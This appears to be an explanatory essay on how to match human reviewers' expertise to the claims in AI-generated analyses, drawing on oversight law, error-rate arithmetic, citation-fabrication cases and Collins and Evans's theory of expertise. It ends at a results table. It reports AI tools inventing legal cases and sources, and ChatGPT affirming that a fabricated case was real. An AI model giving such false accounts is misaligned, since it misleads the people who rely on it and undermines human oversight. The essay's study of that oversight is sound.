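# Matching reviewers' expertise to the claims in AI-generated analyses

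## What checking an AI-generated analysis involves

When an AI system writes a report, proof, forecast or data analysis, somebody has to decide whether to rely on it. Before that decision, a human reviewer checks the work and either approves it or sends parts of it back. Organizations often call this keeping a "human in the loop" and treat it as a safeguard.

How well human review protects against errors depends on whether the reviewer can find them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, build an economic model of human checking that assumes expertise is useful because it improves detection, and that human approval adds nothing by itself. The knowledge a reviewer needs is rarely the same throughout a document, because a document contains many claims and each can require quite different knowledge to check. A claim is one statement that can be right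 or wrong on its own, such as a citation, a statistic or a causal conclusion.

### A constructed example: should a health service fund this drug?

Suppose a national health service asks an AI system whether it should fund a new drug for a chronic lung disease, and the system produces a forty-page report. The drug and all its figures are invented. The report's case rests on five claims:

1. In the main trial, which the report cites, patients on the drug had 18 percent fewer hospital admissions than patients on a placebo.
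2. Pooling that trial with five others gives a reduction of 21 percent.
3. The drug improves scores on a breathlessness questionnaire by four points, a difference that patients notice in daily life.
4. The code of the cost model is correct, and it puts the drug's cost at £32,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is.
5. The health service should fund the drug.

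Anyone with the trial paper and some practice in reading trials can check the first claim by confirming that the figure is in the paper and refers to hospital admissions over the same period. The second claim needs a statistician, because the six trials can differ in whom they enrolled and how long they ran, and software will average them regardless. *Augmenting the Analyst or Assisting the Assistant* (2026), a conference paper on statistics in drug assessment, argues that statisticians should shape the design of AI workflows as well as validate their output, because this field relies on methodological judgment without the formal safeguards of regulatory analyses.

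The same statistician may not know whether four points on a questionnaire matter to someone who gets out of breath on the stairs. A lung physician will have a view, and so will patients.

Checking the fourth claim takes a health economist as well as a programmer. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, recommends which treatments the health service in England should pay for. Its *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes a test in which the firm Estima Scientific had an AI tool rebuild a published NICE cost model from a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs. A line-by-line human check of the 1,500 lines of code found three errors. Total costs and QALYs still differed from the original by 23 or 37 percent, depending on which language model the tool used. Estima attributed most of the gap to different assumptions and modeling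 approaches, and only a little to coding errors. The funding conclusion happened to stay the same, but a programmer who only confirmed each line of code would not have questioned the assumptions.

Specialist training can't settle the fifth claim, because it depends partly on a choice about public money. NICE's committees compare a drug's cost per QALY with a threshold range, among other considerations. For years NICE set that range at £20,000 to £30,000, but in April 2026, after a government decision, it began applying a range of £25,000 to £35,000. At £32,000 per QALY, the invented drug is above the old range but within the new one. NICE itself holds that government should set the range.

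NICE draws on several professions for its own decisions. A recruitment notice for its Technology Appraisal Committee lists hospital doctors, general practitioners, nurses, pharmacists, health economists, public health specialists and health service managers. The published membership of one NICE committee included a radiologist, a psychiatrist, an oncologist, a senior statistician and a lay member. This is good evidence that people who do this work for a living think no single profession has all the expertise it requires. Whether mixed panels catch more errors would need to be tested separately.

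### Checking and judging

The five claims also differ in whether there is a right answer to compare them with. In *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson (2026) points out that people use "human in the loop" for two separate jobs, verification and judgment. In verification, which is "checking" in the strict sense, a reviewer compares an output with a target that somebody specified beforehand, for example to see whether a number matches the paper or a study meets the eligibility rule. In judgment, the reviewer has to choose the target or decide which kind of error is worse.

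Claim 1 can be checked, claim 5 requires judgment, and the three in between require both. A reviewer can recompute the pooled estimate, which has a correct value for a given set of trials and a given method. But there is no single correct answer to whether the trials are similar enough to pool because, as Frederickson notes, the acceptable amount of difference between populations depends on what the comparison is for. A reviewer can also check whether the cost model's code follows its specification, but the specification involves many choices. Even the QALY depends on judgments, since its health weights come from surveys in which, as NICE explains, members of the public rate how good or bad different states of health would be.

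Reviewers can also disagree about items that seem to have a clear right answer. In *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction* (2025), people assessed data that AI systems had extracted from research papers. They disagreed most about the vaguest field, the description of the patient population, but they also disagreed substantially about a simple two-way classification of the type of measure.

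This matters for the later discussion of error rates, because a reviewer can miss an error only where there is a fact to get wrong. If two competent people disagree about funding the drug, neither has necessarily overlooked anything, and a third reviewer would add another opinion without settling the question. Frederickson recommends making the decision rule and the trade-off explicit. Once the health service has adopted a rule such as "fund anything under £35,000 per QALY", anyone who can compare two numbers can check part of claim 5, though the rule itself remains a judgment that someone must take responsibility for.

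### What a sign-off is worth

For claims that have a right answer, two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags. Readers need both, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate but gives no information about which claims are wrong. Any reviewer can catch more errors by being more suspicious, without knowing any more, but will also raise more false alarms. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, staff who catch 50 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent catch 79 percent if they let false alarms rise to 20 percent.

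A third number belongs to the work and not to the reviewer. It is *p*, the chance that a claim of this kind is wrong before anyone looks at it. Together the three give the chance that a claim is wrong even though the reviewer signed it off:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of all claims that are both wrong and approved by the reviewer. The denominator is the share of all claims that the reviewer approves, whether right or wrong.

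Of 1,000 claims with *p* = 0.2, 200 are wrong and 800 are right. With *f* = 0.1, the reviewer flags 80 of the right ones by mistake and signs off the other 720. If the detection rate (*d*) is 0.3, the reviewer catches 60 of the wrong claims and signs off 140, so about 16 percent of the 860 signed-off claims are wrong. If it is 0.9, the reviewer signs off only 20 wrong claims, about 3 percent of 740. If the reviewer flags wrong claims no more often than right ones (*d* = *f*), the formula returns *p*, the same 20 percent as before the review, so the sign-off carries no information.

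Now let a lung physician sign the whole drug report. Suppose this physician would catch 90 percent of errors about what the questionnaire score means, and 30 percent of errors in the cost model. The signature looks the same next to both claims. A reader who takes the 3 percent figure to hold for the cost model, when the true figure is 16 percent, has false assurance: a gap between the confidence that the sign-off creates and the confidence that the reviewer's real detection rate justifies. Here the gap is about 14 percentage points. (It concerns one claim; the chance that all five are right is a further calculation.)

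These values are plausible. In *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?* (Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), experts classified 100 intermediate outputs of an AI workflow for assessing cancer drugs and found 40 wrong. With *p* at 0.4, the two results above become 34 percent and 7 percent. Only 14 of the 40 errors were material, so *p* depends a good deal on how serious a mistake must be to count.

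Detection rates are harder to measure, because with real errors nobody knows how many the reviewer missed. Researchers therefore plant known errors in a document and check whether reviewers find them. *DeepFact* (2026) altered sentences in AI-written research reports to make them false and hid these among the claims it gave to PhD-level specialists, so it could score the specialists without establishing the truth of every claim. Gan and Gan point out that this method measures detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

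In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If 20 percent of the system's outputs were wrong before review, the formula with these rates would put the error rate among the outputs the experts accepted at about 13 percent. That reduction is probably smaller than most people would expect from an expert's approval.

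### Four reasons a check fails

A reviewer can miss an error for several reasons, and the repairs differ.

A reviewer may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. For example, a programmer may find a cost model's code clean without recognizing that it assumes an implausibly long-lasting benefit. Knowledge can also fade. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort could account for some of the drop.

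The reviewer may also not have looked. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a target of doubling output with AI. The share of code changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while approvals without comment stayed at around half of all changes. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of silent approvals by the median reviewer roughly doubled while the number of commented reviews stayed flat, as one would expect if people were skimming.

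A third reviewer has the knowledge and time to check the AI's answer but defers to it, accepting it because the AI is usually right, without an independent reason to think that this answer is right. For example, a statistician defers if she could recompute the pooled estimate but skips it because the last twenty were fine. Both experts and novices are prone to this.

The last possibility is that nobody showed the reviewer what they needed to judge the analysis. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) gives an example from spatial biology, where researchers map cells within tissue. It notes that running an analysis shows that the code executes, but a reviewer may need the original tissue images and knowledge of the specimen to judge whether the analysis suits the science. Dhaundiyal and colleagues estimated that, in their drug-assessment workflow, reviewing only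 the final output would have left 24 of the 40 errors in place, though only one of the material errors. They assumed which errors each checkpoint would catch and did not observe reviewers, so the numbers illustrate how late review can miss errors but don't measure how often it does.

In all four failures the reviewer signs off on the analysis, so a reader can't tell from the signature which one occurred. A better-qualified reviewer remedies only the first, and will still fail for one of the other reasons if given forty reports a day or only the finished text.

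### Who should do the checking

This question is urgent now because AI systems produce expert-level work faster than people can read it. The tool in NICE's test took 24 minutes to build a model whose code then needed checking line by line. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of code changes grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The research repository arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes part of the rise to AI tools and announces a limit on submissions per author as a stopgap. Mathematicians have the same complaint. The series that includes Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) starts by observing that AI makes papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. Reviewers also can't assume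 that advanced work is free of errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI error-finder on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, which OpenAI's own models had missed.

There are four main views about who should check an AI-generated analysis. The most traditional is that a qualified professional should do it, someone with a recognized credential who is accountable for the result. Others think a credential is too broad a guide and want a specialist who has worked on the exact topic. A third group, drawing largely on AI safety research, thinks a non-expert can do it with structured help, for instance by judging a debate between two AI systems. The fourth view is that the AI should deliver work in a form that people or machines can check without a specialist, such as a proof that a computer can verify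 step by step.

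## The case for sign-off by a qualified professional

Most institutions decided who may approve important work long before AI systems wrote any of it. A structural engineer stamps the drawings for a bridge, an auditor signs the opinion on a company's accounts, and a lawyer signs the papers that go to court. The traditional view extends this practice to AI-generated analyses. A doctor or health economist must sign the drug report, and a lawyer must sign the contract review, before anyone relies on them.

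### What a license offers

A reader who sees a signature usually can't estimate what share of errors the signer catches. A license sets a minimum for that share. Getting one requires passing examinations and often years of supervised work. These requirements don't measure how many errors a person finds in someone else's report, and whether credentials predict this would have to be tested in trials. But the requirements do exclude people who can't read a balance sheet or a clinical trial at all.

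A license also gives professionals something to lose. Clients can sue them for negligence, and their professional body can fine or expel them. This gives them a reason to read carefully, and it means people harmed by a bad report have someone to claim against. A professional can be held accountable even for a judgment that has no right answer, such as whether to fund a drug.

Anyone can confirm a license by looking up a name in a public register. Finding out whether someone understands cost models for lung drugs is much harder, because the person asking would need to know the subject or find another expert, whose expertise would also need confirming. A licensing body does the assessment once for everyone. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans rate credentials below experience as a guide to expertise, but a hospital manager can check a credential without being an expert.

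Finally, courts, insurers and regulators already attach consequences to professional status, and codes of conduct limit what a professional should sign. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them to recognize and work within the limits of their competence. A lung physician following this rule will decline to approve the drug report's cost model and ask for a health economist. If every professional did this, a general license would be enough to get each claim to a suitable person. This works only if the approval form lets reviewers sign for part of a report and they notice where their knowledge ends, which is harder when the text is fluent.

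### What the rules require of the reviewer

The best-known legal description of a human reviewer is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the provision, which requires organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change that wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. The Act's oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, so they often won't apply to an AI-written market forecast or literature review.

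The provision doesn't specify what the competence is necessary for. One employer could take it to mean the ability to judge each output, while another could appoint a manager who has attended a course on the software. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that in practice teams point to an organizational chart and assume this is enough.

The companion provision, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mainly about the design of the system. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. All of this is knowledge about the system, so a personnel officer might know a hiring tool's general weaknesses very well and still be unable to tell whether it has misjudged an applicant's experience in bridge design. Overseers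 who are aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system may also fail to resist it.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a check of a particular claim in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a name. The user may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The article doesn't define competence here either, and two reviewers who are bad at comparing faces will tend to approve the same false matches.

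These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation moved the main date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028, and some systems for public authorities have until August 2, 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty already in force that required organizations to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission and member states must now support organizations in developing that understanding. Cooley's lawyers think the substance of the duty survives, with a lighter burden of proof.

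International Standard on Auditing 620 sets a stricter standard for auditors who rely on an expert from outside accounting, for instance to value a mine or estimate what a pension fund owes. The auditor must evaluate whether the expert has the competence, capabilities and objectivity needed for that work. The standard's guidance gives the example of an actuary who specializes in property and casualty insurance but has limited expertise in pension calculations. Both kinds of actuary might hold the same qualification, so the auditor has to check the expert's specialty as well.

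The auditor must then assess the expert's work, including its important assumptions and methods and the accuracy of the source data. This requires some understanding of the expert's field, but not the ability to do the expert's job. The auditor remains solely responsible for the final opinion. The standard covers only audits of financial statements, and it defines an expert as an individual or organization, which excludes AI systems. But an organization that commissions AI-generated analyses could use the same procedure to choose its reviewers.

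American courts also look beyond the general qualification. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets a witness qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a license is not essential. The party that calls the witness must also show that four things are more likely than not: the expertise will help the judge or jury with a question in the case, the testimony has a sufficient basis in facts or data, the expert's methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the facts.

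In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court agreed with a trial judge that the reliability of expert testimony has to be judged for the specific conclusion the expert draws. A tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert was an engineer who had worked for a tire manufacturer for years. The trial judge did not doubt the engineer's qualifications but excluded his testimony, because his method of inspection could not reliably show that a defect had caused this particular worn tire to fail.

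Rule 702 does not cover AI output that reaches the court without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules drafted a new Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's four tests to the AI output itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Some people who commented on the original proposal had wanted an expert every time, while others thought good test results should be enough.

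Even the expert in the revised draft might not be the right person to check the claim. The law firm Proskauer mentions the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician missed a diagnosis. An engineer could explain how the software works without knowing whether a scan shows a tumor. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, which partly addresses this problem.

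Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published the first version for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance the revised one, which would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking.

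### The outside auditors of AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026. Among other things, they committed to have an outsider assess whether their safety controls work. These auditors will examine companies and their controls, not individual AI-generated reports, but both kinds of review raise the problem of specifying who is qualified to check.

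The safety accord between Trump and six AI companies does not state any qualification for the assessor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the assessor only as an independent external "auditor or evaluator". In December the companies agreed to hire one by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published deadlines concerns the auditors' competence. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still add a qualification requirement.

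Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the argument is sound. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence. Desai notes that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favorable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, which would be false assurance on a large scale.

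### Power and Green on empty oversight

Stating a reviewer's qualification would not satisfy critics who doubt that formal checking does what people expect of it. The accounting scholar Michael Power made the classic argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Auditors can rarely observe directly whether teaching or medical care is good, but they can examine whether an organization has procedures for monitoring quality and keeps records of following them. Organizations respond by producing more procedures and records. The audit may then reassure outsiders while revealing little about the work itself, becoming what Power calls a ritual of verification. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, so the failure doesn't discredit the practice.

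Power's argument implies that sign-offs on AI-generated analyses will certify a process. A reviewer would confirm that the report went through the approved tool, that someone ticked each item on the checklist and that a qualified person signed it, but the report's main conclusion could still be wrong. The same worry applies to the White House accord, since its external auditors will assess the companies' controls.

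One good reply is that professional liability gives the ritual consequences, since an auditor who signs false accounts can lose a lawsuit and their career. Another is that a rule can direct the reviewer to the substance, as the auditing standard does when it requires an assessment of the outside expert's assumptions and data. Power also interprets how institutions behave and doesn't measure how many errors auditors catch, so his book can't show that a given review is an empty ritual. An organization could test this by planting errors in documents and checking whether reviewers catch them, and without such a test it can't rebut Power's criticism.

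Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a more direct case against human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research showed that people were largely unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, because they struggled to judge when an algorithm was wrong and overrode good advice as well as bad. Green argues that the policies can also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and lets the vendor and the agency blame the human overseer when the system causes harm.

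This turns the liability argument around: an overloaded doctor's license supplies someone to blame without giving the doctor any more time to read.

A defender of professional sign-off can answer that much of Green's evidence comes from tools such as risk scores, which give the reviewer a number and little to check it against. A written analysis has citations, calculations and stated assumptions that a competent person can check. Removing the human reviewer would also leave the flawed system in place with nobody responsible for its individual decisions. But Green proposes more than removing the reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review and approve the plan. A professional body could accept these conditions if it gave up the assumption that a license is enough to show that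 oversight works, and it could keep the rest of its case.

### When professionals sign for sources that do not exist

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the automated system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at the same university on a subject outside the professor's field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

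Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool and listed 127 references, down from 141. The firm returned the last installment of its fee. It did not publicly confirm that the AI tool had caused the errors and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief that relied on decisions the chatbot had made up. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. After the judge, Kevin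 Castel, ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, finding that they had acted in bad faith.

Competence and diligence come apart in these cases. Competence is whether a reviewer would recognize an error on examining the claim properly, and diligence is whether the reviewer examines it at all. In the terms of the earlier formula, the detection rate *d* is roughly the product of two chances:

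*d* = *e* × *k*

Here *e* is the chance that the reviewer carries out the relevant check, and *k* is the chance that the check reveals the error. For a reference that does not exist, *k* is close to 1 for anybody who can use a library catalog or a legal database. If *k* is 0.95 and the reviewer looks up 30 percent of the references, the detection rate is about 29 percent. Replacing the reviewer with a world authority whose *k* is 1 raises the rate to only 30 percent, while getting the original reviewer to look up 90 percent of the references raises it to about 86 percent. The lung physician's 30 percent detection rate on the drug report's cost model could instead be due to a low *k*. If the physician already examines every line (*e* = 1, *k* = 0.3), more effort won't improve the rate.

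Deloitte's invented references were mainly a failure of diligence. At three minutes each, looking up all 141 would have taken about seven hours, which is little time for a project of that size. Rudge's specialist knowledge helped because it made an unfamiliar book look suspicious at once, but a junior employee checking the list against a catalog would have found that the book was missing without needing to suspect it.

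*Mata* is a little less clear. Schwartz told the court that he had not realized ChatGPT could invent cases, and his firm's legal database gave limited access to federal decisions. Not knowing how the tool could fail was a gap in competence that helps explain the first draft of the brief. It doesn't explain why LoDuca signed without opening any of the cases, or why both lawyers stood by the citations after their opponents had failed to find them. Castel also called part of the legal analysis in one invented decision gibberish, so an experienced lawyer who read it carefully should have become suspicious.

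In a later case, there was little doubt about the reviewer's competence. Minnesota was defending its law against election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Ellison*, and it submitted a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. Hancock had used GPT-4o in drafting the declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it in January 2025. She accepted that Hancock had the credentials, but found it particularly troubling that he had not verified the citations with reference software, as he normally did for academic articles.

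Liability is supposed to make professionals check what they sign. It probably helps, but not enough. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with AI-invented material. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves and had no professional license at risk, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident, so the collection can't show how well sanctions deter lawyers. It does show that some lawyers kept submitting invented material after the penalty in *Mata* was reported around the world. The law firm Baker Botts still tells lawyers in one Virginia federal district to verify AI-assisted citations and expect sanctions for "ghost citations".

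For errors of this kind, a rule that specifies the check would help more than one that specifies a qualification. An assistant can follow the instruction "Open every cited source and record that you did", and a supervisor can audit it. A rule requiring "necessary competence, training and authority" would probably not have excluded Schwartz or Hancock.

Once a reviewer has established that a source is real, the harder task is deciding whether it supports the claim. Rudge observed that Deloitte's corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several genuine ones, and concluded that the original statements had not been based on any particular evidence. To decide whether the new sources support those statements, a reviewer has to understand both the sources and Australian welfare law. A license in accounting or consulting gives no assurance that even a careful reviewer has this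 knowledge.

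## The case for reviewers from the same specialty

A reviewer with a license in the wrong field may be no better at checking a claim than any other educated reader. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argue that the people competent to judge a disputed scientific question are its "core-set", the scientists who have done experiments or developed theory on it. A core-set may have only a dozen members. They hold the same degrees as other scientists in their departments but differ in their experience of the problem. Collins and Evans give scientists no more authority than the general public on technical questions outside their own specialty.

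One of their examples is a crash staged for television in July 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at high speed into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were also no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask. The evidence in an AI-generated analysis may likewise look conclusive to anyone who doesn't know what a proper test would have included.

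### The table of expertises

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans arrange the kinds of expertise in a "periodic table". It starts with abilities that nearly everyone in a society has, such as speaking the language. The next three levels are specialist knowledge that anyone can get by reading. "Beer-mat knowledge" consists of facts like those printed on pub coasters, which help in a quiz but don't enable anyone to do anything else. Popular understanding comes from journalism and popular books, and is good enough where the science is settled. Primary source knowledge comes from reading research papers.

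The next two levels require spending time with specialists. Interactional expertise is fluency in a specialty's language and judgments without the ability to do the work. People gain it through long contact with practitioners. Some specialist journalists have it, and so do sports coaches who never played. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. People who have it normally have interactional expertise too, since they talk to their colleagues.

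A separate part of the table covers the ability to judge other experts. Ordinary people do this when they discount a salesman's claims or decide that astrologers have nothing to add to astronomy. People who have dealt with one institution for years learn how far to trust its statements. A connoisseur, such as an art critic, can judge work without being able to produce it. Specialists can also judge people who know less than they do about the same subject, but judging someone who knows more works poorly, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a more knowledgeable AI system.

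Referred expertise, the last kind, is judgment carried over from another field. Collins and Evans named it after referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. Their example is the manager of a large physics project who has never worked on that kind of detector but knows from research in a related area what making a contribution involves. In *Expertise revisited II* they divide it into technical skill and the ability to judge people and claims, which can carry over separately.

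### What reading leaves out

The table puts a gap between the third level and the fourth because of tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the standard example is riding a bicycle. Collins studied a case from physics. Russian researchers had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations in a crystal die away, and laboratories in the West took about twenty years to repeat the result. A summary in Cardiff University's *Publications* lists five kinds of knowledge that can pass between scientists when one visits another's laboratory:

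- tricks that the first laboratory kept secret or had no space to print;
- details that neither side mentions because each is paying attention to different variables;
- things a visitor has to see or feel;
- habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do;
- abilities that people have but can't explain, like forming a grammatical sentence.

A longer and franker paper would supply only the first kind.

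Even a reviewer who doesn't have to repeat the experiment needs a sense of which papers to believe, and specialists rarely write that down. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the founder of gravitational-wave detection, published a paper linking his earlier signals to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. When the sociologist Harry Collins asked people in the field about it, he found nobody else who had read it, because most specialists had stopped believing Weber's detections around 1975.

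Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, tested whether software could recognize such papers. They used arXiv's screening filter, which compares a submission's vocabulary and style with those of established research communities. Over one year, the filter had flagged 88 percent of the physics submissions that arXiv later rejected, excluding those the filter could not process. But it classified Weber's 1996 paper as ordinary physics. It also accepted a 1978 acoustics article that a referee had advised Reyes-Galindo not to cite because the article dealt with a "silly polemic". Today's language models are far more capable than a filter from 2015 and might detect a paper's bad reputation from later publications, but those publications may contain little evidence of it if specialists simply ignored the paper.

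South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, relied on this kind of reading in 1999. He urged members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies, and he stopped public hospitals from using it for that purpose. Some of the papers were by scientists who had once led the field, but specialists no longer took them seriously. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate that the policy led to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

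An assistant who opened every source, as a careful law firm now requires, would have approved a report based on those papers, because the citations were real and the papers did claim that the drug was dangerous.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Collins and Evans give more weight to experience than to formal training, and their main example is a group of farmers with no scientific qualifications, from a case studied by the sociologist Brian Wynne. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, rain carried radioactive cesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northwest England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Government scientists first expected the problem to pass within weeks, partly because their model was based on clay soils, which lock cesium in, while the hill soils were peaty and did not. In one experiment, they spread a mineral on the ground to absorb the cesium and fenced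 sheep in on the treated plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater ran off the hills. Many had also farmed near the Sellafield nuclear plant for decades and knew about sheep on mildly contaminated grass. Collins and Evans therefore refuse to call them "lay experts". They describe two groups of specialists in Cumbria, of which the farmers were the one without formal qualifications.

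They use a thought experiment to separate the farmers' expertise from their stake in the outcome. Suppose some London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have had a right to be heard, but the farmers would still have been the ones who could spot a mistake in the experiment.

Collins and Evans argue that only one of the two groups needed to learn the other's language for them to combine their knowledge. The scientists could have acquired enough interactional expertise in hill farming to understand what the farmers were telling them, or someone fluent in both subjects could have spoken for the farmers. In the 1980s, AIDS activists in San Francisco took the harder route of learning the language of clinical trials themselves, and researchers then began to listen to them.

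The Cumbrian case is a strong argument against restricting review to people with qualifications. It doesn't show how often people with long experience are right, since nobody counted the farmers' mistaken warnings.

### The imitation game

Collins spent about a decade attending conferences and dinners with gravitational-wave physicists. He found that he could discuss their technical problems with them, although he could not do their calculations or build their equipment. To test how well he understood the field without doing the work himself, he adapted the parlor game behind the Turing test.

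In the first version, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions. Collins, who is not a physicist, and a second physicist in the field each answered them. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, with the names removed, and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two mistook Collins for the physicist.

The rules helped him because they excluded mathematics and the organizers edited out signs of each writer's style. The result also comes from one unusual person. But other games with larger groups supported the idea that contact with a community is what matters. Color-blind people, who have heard others talk about color all their lives, could pass as people with normal color vision. People without perfect pitch could not pretend to have it, because few of them had spent time with anyone who did.

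Collins repeated the physics test in 2015, when he was seeing much less of the physicists. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes this version, which had eight new questions, such as whether a detector could separate two signals that arrived one second apart. Collins answered them along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Several groups of markers then gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum total of 32. They did not know who had written which answer.

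| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other fields | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
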